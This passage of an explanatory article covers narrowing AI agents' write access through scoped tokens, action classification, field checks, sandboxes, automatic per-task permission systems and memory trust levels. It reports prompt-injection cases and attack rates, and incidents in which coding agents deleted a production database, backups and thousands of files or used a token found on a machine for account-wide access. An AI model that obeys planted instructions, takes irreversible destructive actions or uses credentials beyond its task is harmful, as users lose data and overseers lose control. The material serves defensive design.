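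With a token that could read every repository but write to none, the agent could not have opened the pull request. This is the best evidence in the case that read-only agents are safe, but it is limited, because the agent would still have read the planted instructions and could still have brought the private material into its context. If the same session had included a tool for fetching web pages, the agent could have leaked the material that way. Read-only access removes the routes that depend on writing, and Willison's list suggests that much of the work of preventing theft is finding the others.

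Read-only access protects stored data from damage, provided that the credential enforces the restriction and reads have no side effects. It is also reasonable to consider a read-only agent unlikely to leak data if it answers only the person who asked, in a client that loads nothing from outside, and has no web access. If an agent can search the open web with private records in its context, calling it read-only gives very little assurance that it is safe.

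The other restriction would have worked without making the agent read-only at all. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent would have had no private repositories to read. The planted issue might have got it to post something foolish in public, but not the owner's salary. (Trimming results to the user's rights would have made no difference, since the owner had every right to read his own repositories.)

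Invariant Labs similarly recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. It argues that this rule is more flexible than a token with fixed scope because the user can pick a different repository next time. The firm sells the software that enforces the rule, though a user with a single project could get much the same protection from a token limited to that project. With either limit, the agent could still reply to issues, label them and propose fixes in the repository it was working on.

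## Sorting write actions by what they can change

An agent confined to one repository or help desk can still make very different kinds of changes there. If a company gives its agent general write access to the help desk so that it can correct typos, the agent can also close accounts.

Five questions help to tell such writes apart:

- Can someone undo it?
- How many people or records does it reach?
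- How long does it last?
- Does it leave the organisation?
- Does it change what others may trust or do?

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that receive new requirements partway through a job, divides actions into four classes by how far they can be undone. Some change nothing. Some have an exact inverse, as when an agent removes a label it has just added. Others can only be compensated for. If a refund goes to the wrong customer, for example, the company can ask for the money back or absorb the loss. The last class has no remedy, such as an email that gives one customer's address to another. A better model may send fewer wrong emails, but the paper points out that it can't make an action easier to undo or compensate for once the agent has taken it.

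An action's reach is everything it could affect, which may be more than the person asking for it has in mind. For example, a command to delete everything on a list will delete whatever the list contains when the agent runs it.

How long a write's effects last depends partly on when someone notices them. A rule that sends all billing tickets to the wrong team takes a second to remove, but it misdirects every new ticket until somebody notices and removes it. Writes that leave the organisation, such as messages and payments, are harder to correct because its administrators don't control the receiving system, and the recipient may already have acted on the message or spent the money.

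The last question separates administrative writes, which change what others may see, trust or do, from everyday writes, which add or edit working material such as notes and drafts. The clearest examples of administrative writes are quarantining a record and changing its trust level, the label that shows how far readers should rely on it. This question deserves more weight than the others because an administrative write can change which writes are possible afterwards. Amazon Web Services' guidance on agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, lists as a common mistake any setup that lets an agent raise its own privileges by modifying access policies.

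### Ten actions at a help desk

Suppose a help desk keeps the history of every ticket, so that staff can restore earlier wording. It holds deleted tickets for 30 days, and it has no way to separate two tickets once someone has merged them. An agent there might take any of these actions:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | How long it lasts | Leaves the organisation? | Changes what others may trust or do? |
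|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Yes | One ticket | Until someone sends or deletes it | No | No |
| Send the reply | No, only send a correction | One customer | Permanently | Yes | No, though the customer may rely on it |
| Add a label | Yes | One ticket | Until someone removes it | No | Only if a rule acts on the label |
| Route a ticket to another team | Yes, apart from the delay | One ticket | Until someone reroutes it | No | Only if teams can't see each other's tickets |
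| Issue a refund | Only by recovering the money | One customer | Permanently | Yes | No |
| Merge two tickets | No | Two tickets, perhaps two customers | Permanently | If a customer can see the result | Yes, if the customers differ |
| Delete a ticket | Yes, for 30 days | One ticket | Permanently after 30 days | No | Staff can no longer see it |
| Close a customer's account | Partly: staff can reopen it | One customer and all their services | Until staff reopen it | Yes, the customer loses access | Yes |
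| Change who may see a group of tickets | Yes, but not what people have read meanwhile | Every ticket in the group | Until someone changes it back | If the new reader is an outsider | Yes |
| Edit 500 tickets at once | Yes, from the history | 500 tickets | Until someone restores them | No | Depends on the field |

Drafting, labelling and routing are mostly everyday writes. A company could reasonably let the agent do all three without asking anyone, which would cover much of the tedious work of sorting tickets.

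A sent reply is harder to classify. Nobody can take it back, and it leaves the organisation, but a help desk exists to send replies. Human staff send them all day, and the company accepts the risk because each reply reaches one person and a second message can correct most mistakes. In Anthropic's research, the 0.8% of agent calls classed as apparently irreversible included emails of this kind. So the five answers describe an action but don't determine whether to allow it, because a company may accept one bad answer if the others are good.

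Merging tickets, by contrast, is riskier than it sounds. If the agent merges the complaints of two customers with similar names, each may be able to read the other's messages, and in this help desk the merge is permanent. A bulk edit can also look harmless in a list of permissions because it is the same operation as editing one ticket, but it changes many tickets at once.

The questions don't cover how much money is at stake. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund would fall in the same row of the table, so a company also needs a cap on the amount.

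### The ladders on AWS and GitHub

Large platforms sorted their write actions long before agents arrived, because they needed to share work among people. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* gives five levels:

- List: see that something exists, without its contents.
- Read: view the contents and attributes, without changing them.
- Tagging: change only the tags, which are short labels on a resource.
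- Write: create, change or delete resources.
- Permissions management: change who has access to what.

AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor any policy that includes the last level.

GitHub assigns roles to people instead of labels to actions. Its *Repository roles for organizations* describes a ladder that rises from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, and each role generally includes what the lower ones allow. Even the Read role isn't read-only, since people who have it can open issues, comment on them and review code changes. Only Admin can manage other people's access to the repository. Both ladders therefore separate changes to permissions from ordinary writing.

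GitHub's triage role is the most useful precedent for an agent that sorts tickets. Until 2019 GitHub had only read, write and admin permissions. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) explains that a project that wanted to give a helper more than read access had to let them change its source code. The triage role lets a helper label, assign, close and reopen any issue, but not push code, merge a change or edit other people's comments.

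The Triage role's permissions don't perfectly match the consequences of the actions they allow. Someone with Triage can delete a whole discussion, while deleting an issue requires Admin. They can also hide anyone's comments, which affects what others see. An agent given Triage only to apply labels could do these things too.

The permission ladders differ most on deletion. GitHub classes deleting a repository as an Admin action, while AWS classes deleting a bucket (a container for stored files) as "Write", the same level as putting one file in it. AWS policies can name individual actions, so a customer can still allow the upload and withhold the deletion, but the "Write" label doesn't show that the two differ.

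An action can also belong to two levels. AWS's list of actions for its identity service, which manages users and their permissions, labels attaching a policy to a role as both "Permissions management" and "Write". This does little harm if administrators go by the higher level. But AWS labels adding a user to a group and creating an access key for a user only as "Write". A new group member receives any permissions the group has, and an agent that creates a key for a more powerful user may be able to act as that user. An administrator who allowed every "Write" action in this service but withheld "Permissions management" would therefore not prevent the agent from changing who can do what.

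Tags raise a similar difficulty. AWS recommends limiting agents to resources that carry a particular tag. In an account set up this way, an agent that can tag resources may be able to extend its own access, even though tagging seems like a minor write. The cautious rule is to put each action in the most serious class that fits it. For a help desk, this would be too strict if it meant withholding every label because one triggers an account closure. Withholding only that label would be better, but it requires permissions finer than a level or role.

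### The deleted course database

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production database (the live one that users depend on) of DataTalks.Club, his online community for people learning to work with data. Tom's Hardware put the loss at two and a half years of records. Fortune (2026) attributed it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev described a longer chain of events.

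Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second site on AWS. He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and records what it has built in a state file. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site's Terraform project separate, but he decided to share the existing setup to save money.

The state file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform began building everything again. He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, and it was already creating resources when he stopped it. He then asked Claude Code to show him a list of the duplicates before deleting them, and told it not to touch production. It deleted some of them one at a time.

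Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the real state file from his old laptop. Claude Code unpacked it into the folder where it was working, and he didn't notice. When Claude Code suggested replacing the one-by-one deletions with a single "terraform destroy" command, he agreed. The command removes everything listed in the state file, which now included the production system.

Claude Code was working with Grigorev's own access to the infrastructure, so it could delete the database without breaking in or changing anyone's permissions. Deleting a database counts as a "Write" under AWS's definition. Grigorev had approved the command, and he doesn't blame the agent.

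Asking how much each action could reach would have singled out "destroy". Deleting a named duplicate affects one resource, but "destroy" affects everything listed in the state file, which nobody had checked since the archive arrived. A permission that allowed single deletions but held "destroy" for review would have caught the change even if nobody knew the files had been swapped.

Asking whether the command could be undone would have helped less, because Grigorev thought it could. AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m., but he didn't know that deleting the database would delete those backups too. AWS had kept a hidden copy, which he got back about 24 hours later, after paying for a higher level of support.

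### When the backup goes too

In April 2026, an agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, a cloud-hosting company, and, as in Grigorev's case, the deletion also affected the means of recovery. Tom's Hardware names the customer as PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave it access to the entire account. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway's API, its interface for programs.

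Deleting the volume from Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it. Through the API, the deletion took effect immediately and also made the backups appear unavailable. Railway recovered the data and, that week, extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, which made the command reversible without any change to the agent or its permissions.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a case from September 2026 in which a developer had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The folder of copies contained 614 links to the live files. While clearing it out, the agent followed the links and deleted about 48,000 originals. It also destroyed the stored history in Git, the version-control program that could have restored them, and the developer had no copy elsewhere. The report is based on a Reddit post that has since been deleted, so it is weaker evidence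 than the other two. But it shows that version control doesn't always make edits reversible, because the history may be in a folder that the agent can write to.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes, and Claude accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

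Disasters are more likely to make the news, so these cases don't show how often agents delete things. They suggest a stricter version of the first question: could someone undo this write if the agent also deleted everything else its credential allows it to delete? At the help desk, deleting a ticket would then count as reversible only if the agent couldn't also empty the store of deleted tickets. Grigorev now exports a nightly backup that doesn't depend on the database or Terraform.

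Parkinson and colleagues recommend either banning actions that nobody can undo or requiring approval for every use. They argue that limiting the agent's access to a few minutes isn't enough, because the agent can disclose private data in seconds.

### Small writes that add up

The sorting so far considers each action separately. Suppose the help desk caps each refund at $50, and a service failure leads 5,000 customers to ask for $40 each. Every refund is within the cap, but together they cost $200,000, which nobody has approved.

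*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a running account that charges each action for the loss that would remain after any recovery, such as a cancellation or a returned payment. Trusted software outside the agent identifies the type of action and looks up the charge, so a deceived agent can't lower it by describing a final payment as refundable. If the software can't identify the type, it uses the highest charge that might apply. If the agent, the workflow and the whole organisation each have enough balance left to cover the charge, the software reserves that amount and lets the action proceed. Otherwise it refuses the action or refers it to someone who can approve an exception.

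The paper simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a day. A sudden change in a supplier's prices leads all the agents to try to buy at once. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but recovery varies, so the software deducts 52% of each order's value from the $250,000 budget, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, and the company can place about 32 orders of that size before the software refuses the next.

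When the simulation checked orders only individually, it approved every one, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, the factor was 48. With the budget in place, no run exceeded the limit. Splitting a large payment into small ones didn't get around the budget, because the charge depends on the total value, not the number of payments.

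Staying safe meant that only 14% of the orders in the sudden rush went through, and ordinary purchasing then stalled until the budget refilled. The results also depend heavily on correct charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. When they had the event that triggered the rush also reduce recovery to 25%, 59% of runs exceeded it, even though the account still appeared to be within its limit.

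This is a simulation with prices its designers chose, so it doesn't show that a company could set prices well. The assumption that many agents will make the same mistake together has better support. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, a planted instruction led to the same outside action in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents were working on different tasks.

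A budget of this kind suits refunds, which have an obvious price. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that leaked data and damaged reputations are harder to measure in the same units. Easily reversed edits cause a different problem, because the budget would charge almost nothing for them. If the help-desk agent handled 200 tickets a day and wrongly labelled one in fifty as spam, staff could correct any of these labels in a second, but after three months about 360 customers would have had no answer, and some would have left. A limit on the number of labels wouldn't help, since the agent would be labelling a normal number of tickets, so someone would have to check a sample of the labels.

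## Narrowing write access by tool, resource and field

A help desk that has decided which writes to trust its agent with still needs software to enforce the decision. Suppose the agent's job is to sort new tickets. It may read the incoming queue, route tickets to teams and change their labels, but it may not change who can see a ticket or delete one. In plain pseudocode, the company's policy might be:

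```
refuse any call that no rule below allows

allow  read_ticket    if the ticket is in the "incoming" queue

allow  update_ticket  if the ticket is in the "incoming" queue
                      and the call changes only: team, labels
                      and the new team is billing, refunds or technical
                      and every label added or removed is on the approved list

forbid change_access
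forbid delete_ticket

in every case, the user the agent works for must also have the right to do it
```

The two "forbid" lines protect against someone later adding a rule that allows every ticket tool. If the software applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, the agent still can't delete tickets. Until such a rule is added, the two lines are redundant, because the first line already refuses anything that no rule allows.

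### From the list of tools to the user's own rights

The agent's list of tools is the outermost layer. The client or the agent framework (a kit of ready-made code for building agents) assembles the list, which here would contain only "read ticket" and "update ticket". Shortening the list hides the other tools but doesn't necessarily block them, and it doesn't limit what the agent does with the tools that remain. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools to offer, but by default they don't check each call, including its arguments, before running it. An agent with a refund tool could therefore try to refund any customer any amount, unless the developer had added a check.

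The next layer is the resource, in this case the ticket. The tool server checks the ticket system to see whether the ticket is in the incoming queue, rather than relying on the model's output. This check won't catch an agent that picks the wrong ticket from that queue.

If the agent has its own login with a role that permits updating but not deleting, the ticket system itself can enforce the limit on operations. As with a read-only credential, the limit then applies to every program that uses the login. But operations are often very broad, and "update" may cover both correcting a typo and changing who owns a ticket.

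The tool server, or a separate program in front of it, can also check the fields and values inside a call. In the policy above, this check limits the new team to three choices. It works well for fields with a short list of valid values, though a permitted value can still be wrong, as when the agent sends a complaint about a smoking charger to billing. Free text is much harder to check, since software can check who will receive a reply but not whether the reply is true.

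The last line of the policy checks the call against the user's own rights, so the agent can do only what both its policy and the user's rights allow. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* similarly recommends checking every call against a policy and passing along both the agent's identity and the user's. If the system checked only the agent's rights, a trainee who may not route tickets could have the agent route them for her, making it a confused deputy. If it checked only the user's rights, an administrator's agent would have all of the administrator's powers. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow roles may read or change sensitive data that nobody meant it to reach.

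A harmful call will still pass if both the agent and the user have the right to make it. The comparison also requires a user, and an agent that sorts tickets on a schedule may not have one. The company then has to decide whose rights apply.

Surapani and colleagues' account of least privilege for agents also covers delegation, in which one agent hands part of a job to another. If the second agent starts with the company's full set of tools, the sorting agent can get a ticket deleted by asking the second agent to do it.

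### One allowed call and one refused call

A customer writes that the shop charged her card twice, and her message becomes ticket 2041. The agent reads it and calls "update ticket" to set the team to refunds and add the label "double charge". The tool server finds the ticket in the incoming queue. The call changes only the team and the labels, refunds is one of the three permitted teams, and the label is on the approved list. The employee who started the agent is allowed to route tickets. The server therefore passes the call to the ticket system, which checks the agent's role and makes the change.

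Ticket 2042 contains a request to let the customer's accountant see her messages, and gives an email address. The request may be real, or somebody else may have got into her email. The model treats it as real and calls "update ticket" to add the address to the "visible to" field. The tool is on the agent's list, the ticket is in the right queue, and the agent's role permits updates, so none of those checks would stop the call. The server rejects it, whether or not the request is real, because "visible to" isn't one of the two fields the agent may change.

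The server should give the reason for the refusal, or the model may make several more calls trying to make the same change in other ways. If the call also included a permitted label, the server should still refuse the whole call, because the model could easily mistake a partial update for a successful one and might then tell the customer that her accountant has access.

### When one "update" call does everything

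The second call reached the field check only because this ticket system uses one "update" call for every field. This is convenient for programmers, but it puts everyday and administrative writes under a single permission. A rule that checks only the operation must either allow the call, which lets the agent change who can see a ticket, or refuse it, which stops the agent from adding labels. GitHub's larger merged tools have a similar problem.

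One remedy is to split the tool into two smaller ones, "set team" and "set labels", each of which sends only its own field to the ticket system. The model can't change "visible to" through either tool because neither has an argument for it. A reviewer can also see what the agent may do by reading the list of tools. The drawback is that the company has to write and maintain the extra tools. The login behind them may still permit the full update, so the agent must have no other way to use that login.

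The other remedy is to keep the single tool and check its fields, as the policy above does. The check should list the permitted fields, not the forbidden ones, so that it also blocks any field the software's maker adds later. If the check used a list of forbidden fields and the maker added a "share with partner companies" field, the agent could change that field until someone noticed it and added it to the list.

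The field names in a call can also be misleading. Some systems replace the whole record with whatever the caller sends, so a call that includes only labels might erase the list of people who can see the ticket. Others have a general "custom fields" argument that can contain almost anything. It is safer for the server to work out how the record would look after the call and compare that with the current record. This comparison also catches an agent that removes a "legal hold" label while adding a harmless one.

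Splitting the tool is probably better for the sorting agent, which needs only two kinds of change. For an agent that needs to edit forty fields, checking the fields is more practical, because forty small tools would clutter its tool list.

### Snowflake's Restricted Session Scopes

An agent that analyses data may need to create new tables frequently, and nobody can list their fields in advance. Snowflake, a cloud data platform, offers a limit based mainly on where the agent writes. Its Restricted Session Scopes limit what an agent can do while using somebody's account. The agent gets only those of the user's permissions that the scope allows.

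Snowflake's sample scope has three main parts:

- The agent may read data, discover what tables and other objects exist, and run programs such as AI functions anywhere in the account.
- It may write data and manage objects only in one database, called AGENT_SANDBOX.
- It may not use any of four roles. Three are administrative, and the fourth, DATA_GOVERNOR, reveals personal details that the system normally masks.

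Suppose an administrator asks an agent to compare refunds by region. The agent can read the live sales tables and build a summary table in the sandbox. If it tries to delete a sales table, the attempt fails, even though the administrator could delete it herself. The agent also can't grant itself new rights through the administrator's roles.

An administrator can apply a scope to every agent session in the account or only to one user's agent sessions. Users can restrict their own sessions further in CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent, but they can't loosen the administrator's limits. According to Snowflake, many early customers started with a built-in read-only scope and wrote a more tailored one after seeing what their agents needed.

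This arrangement suits everyday writing because the agent can draft freely and make mistakes in the sandbox without anyone having to approve each table. But the agent can still read the whole account, so it could disclose anything that isn't masked. The sandbox could add to that risk if the agent copies a confidential table into it and more people can open the sandbox than could open the original. The company should therefore restrict who can read the sandbox as well as what the agent can write outside it.

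The ceiling also applies only to sessions that Snowflake recognises as agent sessions. It recognises its own agents, and outside agents can identify themselves when they connect. Snowflake would presumably treat an outside program as an employee if the program logged in with that employee's ordinary credentials and didn't identify itself. Snowflake's description is a product announcement and includes no measurements of how well the scopes work.

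### Why shells and browsers need a different limit

All these rules work only if a call's name and arguments show what it will do. Calls to a shell, the program that runs typed commands, often don't show this. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tests its permission system on Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. Pi has four built-in tools: read, write, edit and bash. The first three take a file's location as an argument, so a checker can easily confine them to one folder. But bash, a common shell, takes a command as a single piece of text.

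A shell command can do almost anything the user can do at a keyboard. A rule might block "rm", the usual command for deleting files, but the agent could delete the same files with a few lines of Python. It could also write a script with its permitted file-writing tool and then run it. Even a list of safe commands can let deletions through, because "find", which normally just searches for files, has an option that deletes everything it finds.

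Browsers cause much the same problem. The tool server handles a click the same way whether the button is labelled "Save draft" or "Close account". In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) present a system of rules for tool calls, which they acknowledge doesn't cover clicks on a screen. They suggest that future rules could restrict clicks to a region of the screen, but the layout of many web pages changes when a banner appears or the window is resized. Logging the browser in with an account that has no right to close anything would be more reliable.

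Coding agents often limit a shell's write access by file location instead. The operating system runs the shell in a sandbox where it and every program it starts can change files only inside the project's folder (the working directory). The limit holds whether the agent deletes a file with "rm" or Python, because both delete files through the operating system. The agent can edit, test and delete within the project without anyone having to interpret its commands.

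A checker that only reads the location written in a command is much weaker than an operating system that enforces the limit on files' true locations. The 614 links described earlier were all inside a folder of copies, so such a checker could have approved the deletions. The operating system would have blocked them because the originals were outside the folder.

An agent that can write only to the working directory can still damage the project's files, including its version history if that is stored there. It can also alter a build script that a developer might later run with her full permissions.

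A limit on local files doesn't restrict what a command does over the network, either. It would not have saved Grigorev's database, which "terraform destroy" deleted on AWS. Agents with a shell need a separate limit on network access and shouldn't be able to reach powerful credentials. According to *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs low-risk operations automatically and asks the user before high-risk ones such as network access.

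### Four systems that choose permissions for each task

A company can write its sorting agent's policy once and leave it in place for months, but a personal assistant that summarises email in the morning and books a flight in the afternoon needs different permissions for each task. Researchers have built several systems that work out the permissions for each task automatically.

**Progent** uses a language model to draft the policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside, and ordinary software to enforce it. As in the help-desk policy, each rule covers a tool and its arguments, "forbid" rules take precedence, and the software refuses any call that no rule allows.

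The policy can change as the agent learns more. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, which are to summarize the user's inbox and send the summary over Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs to read other emails and post a message, so the model proposes new rules. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model can narrow the posting rule to that one recipient.

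An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares each proposed policy with the current one. A change is a narrowing if the new policy allows no call that the current one forbids. Narrowings take effect automatically, and any other change needs approval. If instructions injected in an email lead the model to propose a policy that allows forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the solver will classify the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

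*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler categories. It first reads an agent's code to find its tools, then runs each one to see what it does. By default, it labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that make lasting changes as high-risk.

The model proposes the agent's next calls. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed. If they are mixed, the high-risk calls wait for a later step. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call, based only on a short summary of the task's progress. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which an injection may have influenced. But the summary is partly based on tool output, so hostile text could still affect it.

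**Risk-aware causal gating** hides dangerous tools until there is a reason to use them. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) label each tool with what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what approval it requires. Software then searches for the best chain of tools from the current situation to the goal, and shows the model only the tools for the next step. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted program or the user has recorded the required approval. To answer an email, for example, the agent might search for it, read it, draft a reply and send the reply. The sending tool appears only at the last step, after the software has confirmed the recipient.

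The software scores a chain by adding its number of steps to λ times its total risk, and ranks chains with lower scores first. Low-risk tools count as 0, medium-risk tools as 1 and high-risk tools as 4. The company sets λ higher the more it wants to avoid risk. If λ is 2, a one-step chain using a high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so it ranks behind a four-step chain using only low-risk tools, which scores 4.

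**MiniScope** chooses among permissions that services already offer. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give another program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Each OAuth scope permits a certain set of calls, and MiniScope compares these sets to find which scopes are broader. The agent submits its plan, and a solver weights each scope by the number of calls it permits, then picks the combination with the lowest total weight that covers every planned call. The user then approves any scopes the agent doesn't already have, and MiniScope blocks calls outside them.

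The published results are not all comparable:

| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Completed tasks, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Similar, but shown only in charts |
| Progent on ASB, a test with ten kinds of agent | 70.3% and 3.9% | Similar, but shown only in charts |
| AgenTRIM on AgentDojo | 24.3% and 2.3% | 71.1% and 77.1%; under attack, 60.4% and 69.2% |
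| Causal gating on RiskGate, its designers' own test | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| MiniScope on ten applications | Not measured | Not measured |

### How far to trust the results

Progent and AgenTRIM both ran on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but attacks succeeded against their undefended agents at quite different rates. The gap between 1.0% and 2.3% therefore doesn't show which system is safer. GPT-4o is also an old model, but Progent still helped with a more resistant one, Claude Sonnet 4, reducing the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

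Progent's main result comes from a setting in which the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and most of the protection came from the rules the model wrote. The model's initial policy, without later updates, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this took less reviewing than approving every call would.

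Progent's effect on how much work agents finish is less certain. Shi and colleagues report that completion stayed about the same in their May 2026 version. Betser and colleagues had previously reported a clear drop, using another group's figures for an earlier version.

AgenTRIM's agent completed more tasks than the undefended one even though the system takes tools away, probably because of its progress summaries. Betser and colleagues noticed that agents often called the same tool repeatedly, and completion fell significantly when they removed the summaries. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, AgenTRIM's agent completed slightly fewer tasks than the undefended one (66.0% versus 67.4%). The system also took about 1.85 times as long as the undefended agent and cost twice as much.

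Most of the attacks that still worked against AgenTRIM used a single planted instruction to visit a website. That instruction succeeded about half the time, because the system treats fetching a page as a low-risk read. A company could label the page-fetching tool high-risk, but when Betser and colleagues labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks.

RiskGate has 182 tasks with simulated email, calendars and files, and Iyer and Babu planted attacks in 80 of them. Their main test replaced the model with a program that obeyed every planted instruction if the tool it needed was visible. Causal gating let 0% of attacks through, but this result follows directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the software has removed. A similar filter without the approval requirement let 25% of attacks through.

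Iyer and Babu also tried seven real models, and all of them scored the same: 25% with the simpler filter and 0% with the gate. Where the service supported it, the test forced the model to choose one of the visible tools, so these scores reflect the list of tools more than the models' judgement. The gate also doesn't check a visible tool's arguments. At the help desk, it could hide "delete ticket" but would not stop the agent from using "update ticket" to change "visible to".

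Zhu and colleagues compared the scopes MiniScope chose with those chosen by language models, on requests that a model had written for Gmail, Slack and eight other real services. They didn't test MiniScope against attacks or measure whether agents completed their tasks. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a request took. It can't stop an agent from misusing a scope that the user has already granted, and some scopes are broad.

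A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorise the call that fetches a calendar's description, and the same is true of 24 of the service's 37 calls. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their solver's answer is unique. Suppose either of two scopes would be enough for a task, one letting the agent read calendar settings and the other letting it read events. Neither scope includes the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to choose. MiniScope would choose the one that permits fewer calls, but a user with private appointments might prefer the settings scope even if it permits more.

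### What narrow permissions cost

The most obvious drawback is that the policy can block legitimate work. Suppose the sorting agent sends a ticket to billing that belongs with refunds. The agent can't correct the mistake, because the ticket is no longer in the incoming queue. The company could add a rule that lets the agent move tickets it has routed in the last hour, but somebody would first have to foresee the problem or hear about it from a customer whose ticket went to the wrong team.

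Automatic systems make such mistakes too. When Iyer and Babu set λ to 0.5, their software favored risky shortcuts but then withheld them. Half the tasks that required an approved action failed, and overall completion fell to 89%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed policy can leave out access a job needs while granting sensitive access it doesn't need. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks blocked.

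Writing the rules takes work, and it is easy to make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent's handwritten policies. But on ASB, Shi and colleagues' handwritten rules stopped every attack, while the rules the model wrote let 3.9% through, mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. A person who already knew which tools to trust could tell them apart.

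Having a model write the policy saves much of this labour, but the policy may be too broad. Zhu and colleagues gave models an agent's plan and asked them to choose the least access the plan required. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, while two open models managed only 20–34%. For tasks across several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more calls than necessary on average, while one of the open models permitted more than twice as many. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The task is difficult partly because scope names can mislead. In Microsoft's Outlook, for example, Mail.Read sounds like part of Mail.ReadWrite but isn't.

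People also grant too much access. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors (ready-made links to other services) in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their listed functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only functions for reading email, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete email.

Narrower permissions mean more questions for the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope prompted the user for confirmation on 18–60% of them, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who always chose "Always allow" answered only the first few questions, but the agent then kept every permission it had requested.

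Policies can widen in the same way. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over the life of a grant. Suppose the shop sets up a warranty team, and the sorting agent's attempts to route tickets there fail. A busy administrator changes the rule from three named teams to "any team", which stops the errors but also lets the agent send customers' complaints to the press office. Adding "warranty" to the list would have fixed the problem just as quickly without allowing this.

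## Quarantine and trust changes in a shared memory

Suppose the help desk adds two more agents, one to draft replies and one to prepare refunds. The three agents and the human staff share a store of notes about what has worked, such as "Error 51 after a change of surname: ask the customer to sign out and back in." An agent searches the store when it opens a ticket, reads the closest matches and often adds a note when it finishes. The agents need to write to the store every day, because with read-only access they could use it but never improve it.

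Each note also has a trust level between 0 and 1, and anyone with the right permission can quarantine the note. Changing the trust level or quarantining the note takes one short call, which could easily go through the same "update note" tool used to correct a typo.

### What each operation does to the other readers

| Operation | Effect on the other readers |
|---|---|
| Search | None, unless the store ranks notes by how often they match |
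| Read | None, with the same exception |
| Add a note | One more note may appear in their results |
| Edit one's own note | They get new text under the trust level the old text had |
| Flag | They still get the note, with a warning beside it |
| Quarantine | They stop getting the note, probably without knowing that it existed |
| Release | They get the note again, and may assume that somebody has checked it |
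| Lower trust | The note moves down their results, perhaps out of sight |
| Raise trust | The note moves up their results, and they rely on it more |
| Delete | They lose the note, and nobody can release it |
| Change access | Some readers gain or lose the note, along with any customer details in it |

An agent's edit to its own note is an everyday write only until somebody verifies the note. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the refund agent's note and sets its trust to 1.0. If the agent then rewrites the note, the new text has full trust even though nobody has checked it. The server should therefore return a note to the default trust level whenever its text changes.

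An agent that lowers a note's trust score can cause the note to be deleted later if the memory store removes old entries with low scores. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tests a defence based on trust scores that includes such a clean-up step.

### Why raising trust is stronger than writing

Memory stores usually search by meaning. Software compares the query with each note and gives the pair a similarity score, here from 0 to 1. A simple way to take account of trust is to multiply:

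score = similarity × trust

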